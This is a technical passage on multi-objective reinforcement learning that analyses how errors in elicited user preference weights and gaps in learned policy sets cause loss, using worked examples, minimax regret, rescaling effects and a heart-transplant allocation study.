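The last training run finds D, which leaves the user worse off. The elicited utility equals the true utility plus 0.2 × (v₁ − v₂), so policies that favour the task get a bonus. D's bonus is 1.00, which outweighs the 0.75 by which its true utility falls below C's. E's bonus is 2.00, but its true utility is 2.50 below C's, so adding E does no harm once C is in the set.

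When the learned set contains only A, C and E, the maximum utility loss is 0.5 and 2δ is 4.0, so the bound on the loss for linear utilities is 4.5. Completing the set lowers the bound to 4.0 but raises this user's loss from 0 to 0.75.

Adding policies to the learned set can't lower the true utility of the selected policy by more than 2δ, where δ bounds the error in the elicited utility on every policy in the enlarged set. The elicited utility may be badly wrong on a new policy, which would make δ large.

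Something similar happens when an agent trains on a proxy reward, a flawed stand-in for what the designers want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports a test in which giving the agent finer control over its actions left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. Finer control gives the agent more policies to choose from, much as further training runs do for the selection phase. In another test, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. Similarly, the loss in the table falls to zero and then rises.

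*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses the learned reward for language models trained on human preferences as a weighted sum of a true part, which measures whether people would accept an output, and a spurious part. The spurious part can dominate the selection as training optimises the reward more aggressively. In a two-output example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward seemed predictive. The elicited utility above also consists of a true part and a spurious bonus, but neither result concerns a choice from a learned set.

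### The average over users

The examples so far use hand-picked users. To see the overall effect, suppose w₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the elicited weight is always off by e in the same direction.

Each switch point affects only the users whose true weight is within e of it on one side. They make up a share e of all users, and their average distance from the switch point is e/2. If J is the total change in the two returns at a switch point, that switch point adds J × e²/2 to the average selection loss. From A to E, the task return rises by 10 and the safety return falls by 10, so the values of J add up to 20 whichever policies lie in between. The average selection loss is therefore 10e² for every learned set that contains both A and E, as long as no switch point is closer than e to either end of the range.

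Removing C moves selection loss from users near 0.4 and 0.6 to users near 0.5 without increasing the average, so the average total loss rises only by the average coverage gap, 0.05.

The table shows the average total loss for small and large errors. (For e = 0.3, some users lie too close to the ends of the range for the simple formula, and the figures take this into account.)

| Learned set | Average coverage gap | Average total loss, e = 0.1 | Average total loss, e = 0.3 |
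|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| A, B, D, E | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| A, C, E | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| B, C, D | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

With an error of 0.1, the complete set is best. With an error of 0.3, the set without the two extreme policies is better, because a badly wrong weight can no longer lead to A or E being selected. In this example, adding policies between the extremes always helps on average, but adding the extremes helps only if the error is below 0.2. These results depend on users' weights being evenly spread. If many users had weights near 0.5, a missing C would increase the loss more.

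### The learned set can change what a weight means

Designers often rescale the objectives before applying weights, so that returns in different units become comparable. They commonly map each objective's lowest return in the learned set to 0 and its highest to 1. The same weights then represent different trade-offs for different learned sets.

Suppose the learning phase found only A, B and C. Their task returns have a range of 7 and their safety returns a range of 3.

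| Policy | Returns | Rescaled task | Rescaled safety | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | (4, 9) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| C | (7, 7) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

A user who values a unit of each return equally tells the designers that the objectives are equally important. Rescaling divides each weight by the range of its objective, so the weights on the original returns are in the ratio 0.5/7 to 0.5/3, or 0.3 for the task and 0.7 for safety. The selection phase then picks B, and the user loses 0.5, although C was in the set.

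The coverage gap is zero for this user because they would never choose D or E. But if the learning phase had found them, both ranges would have been 10, and the same answer would have led to C.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove the same result for training. They train one network to manage a hybrid truck's power system under six objectives, including fuel use and battery ageing. If the training algorithm divides each objective by its spread within a group of runs before applying the weights, the effective weights become proportional to wᵢ/sᵢ, where wᵢ is the intended weight on objective i and sᵢ is its spread. If all the spreads differ, the effective weights match the intended ones only when all the weight is on one objective. Each effective weight differs from the intended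 one by at most a factor equal to the largest spread divided by the smallest. In the example with A, B and C, this bound is 7/3, and the weight on the task falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a factor of 1.7.

Rownak and colleagues avoid the distortion by applying the weights first and then normalising the total. They acknowledge that other researchers recommend normalising each objective before weighting, because otherwise the objective with the largest spread has the most influence on training. Normalising each objective first distorts the weights if they represent the value of one unit of return, but it is necessary if they represent the share of influence each objective should have.

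Current methods use ranges that depend on what training has found. *GraphAllocBench* scales each objective between its worst value and the best value found so far. Suppose the worst values are 0, the best task return so far is 7 and the best safety return is 10. Equal weights on the scaled objectives then give the task an effective weight of 0.59, which falls to 0.5 once training finds E. The paper notes that the moving scale may make training unstable, but that the agent eventually learns the optimal behaviour. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* rescales each trajectory's rewards by the lowest and highest rewards among trajectories with similar preferences, so one rescaled unit can represent different amounts in different parts of the front.

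A scale that doesn't depend on the learned set avoids this problem. IPRO, the algorithm of Röpke and colleagues, starts its search in a box that could provide one. The box gives a range of 0 to 10 on both objectives before the algorithm has found B, C or D. However, the lowest return on an objective may come from a policy that nobody would want. If a useless policy had returns of (0, −20), the safety range would be 30, and equal weights would put an effective weight of 0.75 on the task. The user who wants C would get D and again lose 0.5.

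### Do people adjust their weights to the range?

Rescaling causes no loss if users adjust their weights in proportion to the ranges. When the set is A, B and C, a user who values both returns equally should give the task a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, because the task return varies by 7 and the safety return only by 3. Decision analysts have tested since the 1970s whether people adjust their weights this way.

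Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, asked students to weight six attributes of apartments and of possible sites for a gas plant. They then changed the range of one attribute, such as the number of break-ins per year, and asked for the weights again. Although told to take ranges into account, the 20 students whose answers were usable did not adjust their weights properly. In a second experiment with a simple choice of cars, they doubled the range of one attribute and asked directly whether the weights should change, and most students said no. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have a plausible range in mind and don't change their weights when the set of alternatives changes.

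Later experiments found that people adjusted weights to the attribute range, but too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found this with two elicitation methods, though the bias was smaller with a regression procedure than with direct judgments of ratios. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods. Direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Swing weights and trade-offs between attributes did, but too little. For swing weights, people judge how much it matters to move an attribute from its worst to its best value. Trade-offs were also biased toward the most important attribute, giving it more weight than the other methods did. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found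 that swing weights and trade-offs responded more to the range than direct ratios did.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews these experiments using an index that is 0 if people don't adjust and 1 if they adjust fully. The index averaged 0.34 in von Nitzsch and Weber's study. In Fischer's, it was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. One study in the review found relatively strong adjustment. In another, people ignored the range in five of six experiments but adjusted substantially in the sixth, which used arbitrary scales that they could not relate to anything they knew. A robot's safety return may be just as unfamiliar to its users, so the results for apartments and cars may not carry over to value vectors.

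Partially adjusting the stated weight can still lead to the wrong policy. With policies A, B and C, the user has to raise the stated weight on the task from 0.5 to above 0.61 to get C. If the user goes only halfway to the correct 0.7, the stated weight is 0.6, which corresponds to 0.39 on the original returns, and the selection phase still picks B.

Monat gives an example with three cars priced at $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. The buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. When each attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 10 over the three cars, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive scores 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3 by mistake). Yet the most expensive car is better on everything but price and costs only $200 more. With weights adjusted to an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still scores higher, 5.07 to 4.94.

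Monat recommends fixed scales instead, which run from a value the buyer considers terrible to one they consider excellent, here from $20,000 to $12,000. In an experiment with 42 students and staff, the middle car cost $100 more than the cheapest and was at least as good on everything else. Even so, 6 people preferred the cheapest car when Monat used swing weights and rescaled each attribute to the three cars, while nobody did with fixed scales. However, Monat designed the experiment around nearly equal prices and judged the answers by which car seemed obviously better, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often.

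### What comparisons of learned policies can't reveal

Asking users to compare learned policies reveals only which side of each switch point their weight lies on. If the learned set is A, B and C, the switch points are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A user who prefers C to B could have any w₁ from 0.4 to 1.

Suppose the elicitation estimates w₁ as 0.7, the middle of this range, but the true value is 0.45. The error causes no loss while the set contains only A, B and C, because C is the best of them at both weights. If further training adds D and E and nobody repeats the elicitation, the selection phase picks D, and the user loses 0.75.

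With more objectives, comparisons between learned policies may reveal nothing about one of the weights. Suppose three learned policies have returns (0, 10, 5), (7, 7, 5) and (10, 0, 5). Their third returns are equal, so the user's answers depend only on the ratio of the first two weights. If the true weights are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and the elicited weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), both rank the three policies the same way. If training then finds a policy with returns (6, 6, 9), its true utility is 7.2, compared with 6.2 for (7, 7, 5). The elicited utility still selects (7, 7, 5), so the user loses 1.0.

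Shao and colleagues can measure the third weight in this example because their method also compares lotteries that include doing nothing, which earns zero on every objective. They also warn that taking the best policy for each objective may not be enough, because in some problems these policies' value vectors are linearly dependent even though other policies' value vectors would span every direction.

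In the example with a badly estimated third weight, the error did little harm because no policy has a large value on the third objective. When the learned set is incomplete, small values among the learned policies don't guarantee small values among the missing ones. If a policy found later differs from the learned ones by 4 on that objective, the same error of 5 in the weight changes its utility relative to theirs by 20.

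Another error arises when the elicitation assumes that the user had more options than the set contained. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this for robots that infer a person's goals from their choices. Wrong assumptions about the available options can distort the inferred reward, and sometimes the robot concludes the opposite of what it should.

A gap in the learned set can cause an error in the elicited utility that remains after the gap closes. In the five-policy example, suppose C is missing and a user with a true w₁ of 0.45 picks B. A program that wrongly assumes C was available infers that w₁ is between 0.2 and 0.4, which rules out every weight at which C is best. If training finds C later, the program still won't offer it, and the user keeps losing 0.25.

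### Training only near the elicited weights

Designers can save computation by training policies only for weights close to the elicited ones. If the elicited weights are wrong, the learned set has few policies suited to the user's true weights.

On the quarter-circle front of radius 10, a user has a true w₁ of 0.45 and an elicited w₁ of 0.7. One designer trains 11 policies at weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, and another trains 11 at weights from 0.6 to 0.8.

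| Weights used in training | Loss with elicited w₁ = 0.7 | Loss after correction to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The broad and narrow sets both contain the policy that is best at a weight of 0.7, so the loss is the same with either set until the error in the weight is corrected. Correcting it removes nearly all of the loss with the broad set but leaves 0.31 with the narrow set, because the closest policy in the narrow set is the one trained at 0.6. Even if the elicited weight is right, the narrow set has little benefit, since for a user between 0.6 and 0.8 it reduces the largest coverage gap from about 0.03 to 0.001.

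Linear support and IPRO choose where to train without using the elicited weights, so an elicitation error can't affect which policies they find. But they also use training time on compromises this user may never want.

*Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) takes an approach between the two. The user picks a favourite from the current set after every iteration, and the algorithm then searches only for policies that improve on it within set bounds. This gives a dense set of policies in the region the user prefers. Users choose among actual policies instead of stating weights, and they may be able to correct an early mistake by returning to an older policy outside the current region. In tests with artificial users, the method reached a preferred policy faster than non-interactive training when the preferences strongly favoured one objective. Zeng notes that the search can get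 stuck in local optima. Returning to an older policy helps only if earlier iterations found one close to what the user wants.

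## Choosing a policy when both errors are present

Elicitation usually narrows the weight to a range, and the learned set may lack the best policy for part of that range. A designer can pick a policy that does reasonably well across the range, or spend more effort on elicitation questions, training or measurement.

### Minimax regret

Suppose a user's answers show only that w₁ lies between 0.35 and 0.65. A policy's regret at a given weight is the best achievable utility minus the policy's own utility. This is the total loss for a user with that weight. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret over the range is smallest.

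| Policy | Regret at 0.35 | Regret at 0.5 | Regret at 0.65 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 2.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| E | 3.75 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Equal mix of B and D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The rule picks C, and no user in the range loses more than 0.25. If the learning phase missed C, the best single policies are B and D, each with a largest regret of 1.5. Choosing between them at random halves the largest expected regret to 0.75, but a user with w₁ = 0.65 who gets B still loses 1.5.

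*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies minimax regret to tasks where the user can't give exact rewards for every state and action. The paper contrasts it with maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case utility and tends to be overcautious. For example, if w₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.45, maximin picks C because C's utility never falls below 7, while B's can fall to 6.75. But a user with w₁ = 0.1 loses 2 with C and only 0.5 with B. Minimax regret picks B among the single policies, because it counts a low utility against a policy only if another policy would have done better.

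The guarantee fails if the true weight is outside the range, and one mistaken answer can exclude it. A user with w₁ = 0.38 values B at 7.1 and C at 7.0, and could easily say that C is better, which would rule out every weight below 0.4. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) keep every weight that fits the answers up to a fixed error. With an allowed error of 0.2, the same answer rules out only weights below 0.36, so the true weight stays in the range. The wider range can raise the largest regret.

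Regret can also be used to choose which questions to ask. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each. Each question asked whether a particular reward was at least a certain amount. Their method gave priority to rewards that had a wide range of possible values and were collected often by the current policy or by the policy that would beat it by the most. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50, but needed more to prove that the policy was near-optimal.

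At the end, the ranges of the rewards still had 68% of their original total length. Always halving the widest range reduced this to 16%, but regret fell more slowly. Learning enough to choose a policy can therefore take far fewer questions than learning the user's full preferences.

### Minimax regret with an incomplete set

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, study a setting with both errors. The user's reward function is uncertain, and the computer has only some of the nondominated policies, which are those that are optimal for some possible reward function. With linear utilities, the full set of nondominated policies is a convex coverage set for the weights consistent with the user's answers.

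Let ε be the largest coverage gap over the possible reward functions. Calculating regret with the incomplete set underestimates the true minimax regret by at most ε, because the calculation doesn't compare against the missing policies. The resulting policy's largest regret is provably within 2ε of the smallest possible.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. Let R be the chosen policy's largest regret against the incomplete set. Its largest regret against all policies is at most R + ε. R can't exceed the true minimax regret, since regret against fewer policies is never higher. So the chosen policy's largest regret against all policies is within ε of the true minimax regret.

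However, this result assumes that the designer can choose from all policies, which is possible in a small task with known transition probabilities. The incomplete set only limits which policies the choice is compared with, so the linear programme could still construct C if C were missing from that set. A selection phase that has only the learned policies can't construct C.

A similar limit holds for the selection phase if it can mix policies. For any policy, an ε-convex coverage set has a mixture that is at most ε worse at every weight, by the minimax argument used earlier for nonlinear utilities. The best mixture's largest regret is therefore at most ε above the smallest possible. In the example without C, ε is 0.5 and the smallest possible largest regret is 0.25, so the limit is 0.75, which is the largest regret of the equal mix of B and D.

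The number of nondominated policies depends mostly on the number of reward parameters. In random tasks with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found an average of 2 nondominated policies with two reward parameters, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. In a separate test with rewards based on two yes-or-no features of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 only raised the average from 3 to 11. An incomplete set of policies can still give an accurate estimate of minimax regret. In tasks with 256 states and six reward parameters, the error fell below 2% after 500 policies. Generating these took under two hours, and each regret calculation then took less than half a second.

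A follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, updates the set of policies while the user answers questions. Each answer shrinks the range of possible rewards, so some policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. The program deletes these and trains others that matter for the remaining range. It stops when R + ε is at most the loss the designer will accept.

They tested this on a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The system has 12 reward parameters, which a caregiver must supply. The initial set held fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies, so that each regret calculation took at most a second. The program had ten seconds between answers to update the set.

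| | Fixed set | Updated set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions until the guaranteed loss fell to 20% of its initial value | almost 35 | about 12 |
| Final result | stalled at about 18% after roughly 40 questions | optimal policy after about 60 questions |

With the fixed set, further questions could not make up for the missing policies.

The same rule can cover uncertainty about the environment. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret over a finite list of possible tasks that may differ in their transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. A designer with several plausible simulators could calculate each policy's regret in each of them, so that the regret includes the effect of errors in the reported values.

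### Expected utility

A designer can also put probabilities on the weights and choose the policy with the highest average utility, instead of guarding against the worst weight. For linear utilities, this is the best policy at the mean weights, such as the rank order centroid.

Mixing policies gains nothing under this rule, because a mixture's average utility is a weighted average of its members' average utilities and can't exceed the highest. If C is missing and w₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65, B, D and their equal mix all have an average utility of 6.5. The mix's largest regret is half that of B or D, but this doesn't raise its average utility.

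The two rules can disagree even with a complete set. Suppose w₁ is 0.65 with probability 0.9 and 0.35 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 0.62, so the expected-utility rule selects D, which has an average utility of 7.1, compared with 7.0 for C. But choosing D over C raises the largest possible loss from 0.25 to 1.5.

Minimax regret can fail in the opposite way, because an unlikely weight can determine the choice. Suppose the answers allow any w₁ from 0.35 to 1, but 95% of users who give those answers have w₁ = 0.45 and 5% have w₁ = 1. Minimax regret selects D among the single policies, because C could lose up to 3 and D at most 1.5. These users lose 0.76 on average with D, but would lose 0.15 with C.

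Maximizing expected utility is reasonable when data support the probabilities and many users or decisions share the gains and losses. Minimax regret is easier to defend when a single user bears the loss, when nobody has good grounds for the probabilities, or when the designer has to guarantee a limit on the loss. If the user's answers are consistent with a wide range of utilities, though, the guaranteed limit may be too high to be useful.

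The disagreement also arises when one network has to serve every preference. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives an example in which one policy is better on average over preferences and another is better in the worst case. It also shows that a policy with the best worst case need not be the best for any particular preference.

With nonlinear utilities, using the mean of an uncertain parameter can select the wrong policy. Suppose the user's utility is the task return if the safety return reaches a threshold t, and 0 otherwise, where t is 3.5 with probability 0.7 and 4.5 with probability 0.3. D is best at the mean threshold of 3.8. But D has a utility of 9 only when t is 3.5, so its average utility is 6.3, while C has a utility of 7 at both thresholds. The designer therefore has to average each policy's utility over the possible thresholds.

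The rule about mean weights also applies to groups. Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people from academic communities to compare outcomes of a heart transplant system on six objectives, then averaged their weights. If everyone's utility is linear, the best policy for the average weights has the highest total utility for the group. The average weight was 0.37 on life years gained per donor (standard deviation 0.17) and 0.28 on survival while waiting (standard deviation 0.20). A policy chosen for the average weights can be far from what an individual participant would choose.

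### Local repair

Designers can train a few more policies for the weights consistent with users' answers. This reduces the coverage gap for those users but does not reduce the error in the elicited utility.

The useful training weights are the ends of the range and any corner weights inside it. As with the whole weight space, the coverage gap within the range is largest at one of these points. With a range of 0.35 to 0.65 and C missing, the only corner weight inside the range is 0.5. One training run there finds C and lowers the largest regret from 0.75 (for the mix) to 0.25. If the learned set is A, C and E, its corner weights are 0.3 and 0.7, both outside the range. Training at the two ends then finds B and D.

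Training at the ends of the weight range also gives a better guarantee. A fixed policy's regret is convex in the weights, so it is largest at one end of the range. With two objectives, the best achievable utilities at the two end weights are therefore enough to calculate the exact largest regret of every policy in the set, without a separate allowance for the coverage gap. For example, without C, a designer who adds the gap of 0.5 to the mix's regret of 0.75 can guarantee only that regret is at most 1.25. Training at 0.35 and 0.65 finds nothing new but lowers that bound to 0.75. With more objectives, the designer has to train at every vertex of the region the answers allow, and the number of vertices can grow quickly.

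Adding policies can hurt a user if the selection phase relies on one wrong weight, as in the earlier example where finding D raised the loss. If the selection phase instead minimises the largest regret measured in this way, adding policies can't raise the largest loss in the range, because the best achievable utilities are fixed and the designer only gains options. A particular user may still end up with a worse policy than before.

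Generalized policy improvement fills gaps in the learned set of policies during execution, without more training. In the two-room task, it removed a coverage gap of 2 at equal weights. But the method uses the elicited weights at every step. If the true weights are equal but the elicited w₁ is 0.8, the robot chooses the task option in both rooms and gets (8, 0). The user again loses 2, this time from selection loss. The agent also has to store and evaluate the action values of every learned policy.

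### Questions, training or measurement

The three-term bound, the coverage gap plus 2δ plus 2Λη, suggests reducing whichever term falls most for a given cost. It can give bad advice because δ counts errors on policies that nobody would choose. Minimax regret gives a sharper version for linear utilities. Let R be the largest regret of the chosen policy within the learned set, calculated from the reported values, ε the largest coverage gap within the allowed range of weights, and η the largest error in the reported values. As in the three-term bound, the error in the reported values counts twice:

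total loss ≤ R + ε + 2η

The designer can stop when this sum is at most the acceptable loss. More questions reduce R, more training reduces ε, and more test episodes reduce η.

The table compares possible next steps when C is missing, the allowed range for the weight is 0.35 to 0.65, and η is 0.1. The last column uses the three-term bound, with the elicited weight in the middle of that range.

| Next step | R | ε | 2η | Sum | Three-term bound |
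|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.45 | 3.7 |
| Ask whether w₁ is above 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| Train at w₁ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Run four times as many test episodes | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 3.6 |

By the three-term bound, the question is the better choice, but training reduces the sum more. A designer who accepts a loss of 0.5 can stop after that training run. In practice, the designer knows only an upper limit on ε, such as the one from linear support, so the sum would be somewhat higher.

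As the tolerance shrinks, the number of policies needed to cover the front grows much faster than the number of comparisons needed to learn the utility. Zilberstein and colleagues show that learning linear weights to within an error of e takes at least on the order of d × log(1/e) comparisons, where d is the number of objectives. With six objectives, reducing the error tenfold takes roughly 20 more comparisons if the constant is about 1, while reducing the coverage gap on a smooth front tenfold takes about 300 times as many policies.

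Estimating values more accurately also takes more training data. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) cites an earlier bound on how much data is enough to estimate action values for every weight vector at once. The bound is proportional to the number of objectives and to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so halving the allowed error quadruples the bound.

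Questions also reduce the training needed. On a smooth front, a question that halves the region of possible weights roughly halves the number of policies needed for a given coverage gap inside it. It therefore makes sense to learn a coarse set of policies for all weights, ask questions, and then train a finer set within the remaining region. The coarse set gives some protection if a mistaken answer has excluded the true weights.

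Questions lose their advantage when the answers are noisy. In one simulation with six objectives, Zilberstein and colleagues aimed for a weight error of 0.05 and let the simulated user misjudge differences in utility by up to 0.1. Their algorithm's weight error stayed below 0.35 but did not reach the target. Real people also get tired. The 26 participants answered about 40 questions on average, and as many as 74. Those who gave up did so after about 8 questions, and the study excluded them.

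With nonlinear utilities, learning the Pareto front and eliciting utilities accurately can both become impractical. For three objectives, IPRO's maximum number of iterations grows about a hundredfold when the tolerance falls by a factor of ten. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, if utilities can be any increasing functions, finding the outcome with the highest total utility for just two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A designer usually has to assume a simpler form of utility and accept the resulting error.

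Stopping the questions as soon as the regret is low has a drawback if the set of policies will change later. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that a regret limit for one set does not generally apply to another, whereas accurate weights remain useful. In the earlier example, a user who prefers C to B has no more questions to answer while the set holds only A, B and C, but C's regret could reach 3 once training adds D and E. The sum above accounts for this only if ε covers the missing policies.

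### Checks before deployment

Before running the selected policy, the designer can find the nearest switch point and show the user the policies on either side. If C is missing and the elicited w₁ is 0.55, the selection phase picks D, and the elicited weight is 0.05 from the point where the choice switches to B. The user then compares D's returns of (9, 4) with B's returns of (4, 9). Someone with a true w₁ of 0.45 would choose B, which reduces the loss from 0.75 to 0.25. This takes one question, and the user doesn't have to think about weights.

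The report on the selected policy should give the margin next to an estimate of the elicitation error. A margin of 0.05 is reassuring if repeated elicitations agree to within 0.01, but not if they differ by 0.1. For a user with a linear utility, the choice between neighbouring policies matters little near the switch point. If the user has a hard threshold, comparing them may reveal it, because the user will reject one of the policies outright.

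It may also be worth showing the user other policies. Parisi and colleagues find the point closest to the user's desired returns, then search within a set distance of it, with objectives scaled from 0 to 1. In the five-policy example, searching within 0.4 of C adds B and D. The user can then see whether giving up a little on one objective gains a lot on another. One of their criteria for the final choice, "minmax regret", measures a policy's largest shortfall from the ideal point, not its loss over possible weights.

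The policy the user would like most may not be near the selected one. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) combines a local search guided by the user's feedback with a sensitivity analysis of the wider front, which looks for valuable options the user may have overlooked. The researchers report a case study with real radiotherapy plans for cervical cancer and a user study on choosing images, and say the results support their aim of making users more confident.

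The elicited utility needs to be tested on questions that were not used to fit it. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten further random questions. The fitted linear utilities predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% when answers of "too close to call" were left out. Accuracy rose to 91% when they also accepted predictions that were wrong by at most 0.1 in utility. Most errors were therefore on close comparisons, where a wrong choice usually loses the user little utility. To see whether a more flexible model would predict better, they also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations. On the 13 participants who wrote explanations, the best language-model method reached 79% and the linear utilities 82%. The sample is small, but it does not suggest that the linear form was the main problem.

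### Evaluation with perturbed utilities

Maximum utility loss and expected utility, as researchers usually report them, assume that the user always gets the best policy in the set, because the same weights choose the policy and score it. Botros and colleagues do define regret for a pair of weight vectors, one that chooses the solution and one that scores it. For a whole set, however, they take the solution with the smallest regret at the user's true weights, which again assumes a perfect choice. A test of the whole process has to keep the choosing weights and the scoring weights separate:

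1. Draw a user's true weights w from a stated distribution.
2. Draw elicited weights ŵ by adding an error to w, or by simulating the elicitation with noisy answers.
3. Select the policy with the highest elicited utility, using its reported values.
4. Score it with w and its true values, and subtract the result from best(w).
5. Repeat for many users and several error sizes, and report the average and largest loss for each.

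The test can also record the coverage gap and the selection loss separately for each user. If best(w) is unknown, the designer can still compare sets by the true utility they deliver, because best(w) is the same for every set.

The largest total loss in the five-policy example can be calculated exactly. In the table, the elicited w₁ can be off by up to e in either direction.

| Learned set | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.3 |
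|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A, B, D, E | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A, C, E | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B, C, D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The e = 0 column gives the usual maximum utility loss, and by that measure the set of B, C and D is the worst. With an error of 0.1, it ties with the other two incomplete sets. With an error of 0.3, it is better than both and as good as the complete set.

The error sizes should come from the elicitation method the designer plans to use, for example from how much the weights vary when the same people answer twice. The test can also include error in the form of the utility by selecting with a linear utility and scoring with a nonlinear one, such as the increasing piecewise-linear functions that Röpke and colleagues sampled. Random errors in the reported values would add the optimizer's curse.

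Such a test would matter in the heart transplant study. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy on the average elicited weights and simulated it on data from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility of an allocation made with knowledge of the future, compared with 66% for the current US policy and 92% for a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years. The elicited weights were used both to train the policy and to score all three.

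The trained policy beats the current one on five of the six objectives and loses only on distance, with 731 miles per donor instead of 610. Only a user who cares a great deal about distance would prefer the current policy, and participants gave distance an average weight of 0.04. The comparison with the simple rule is less certain, because that rule achieves slightly more life years per donor (10.21 against 10.10) and a slightly higher transplant rate within a year (47.8% against 47.5%), while the trained policy does better for disadvantaged patients. A moderate error in the weights could reverse the ranking of these two policies.
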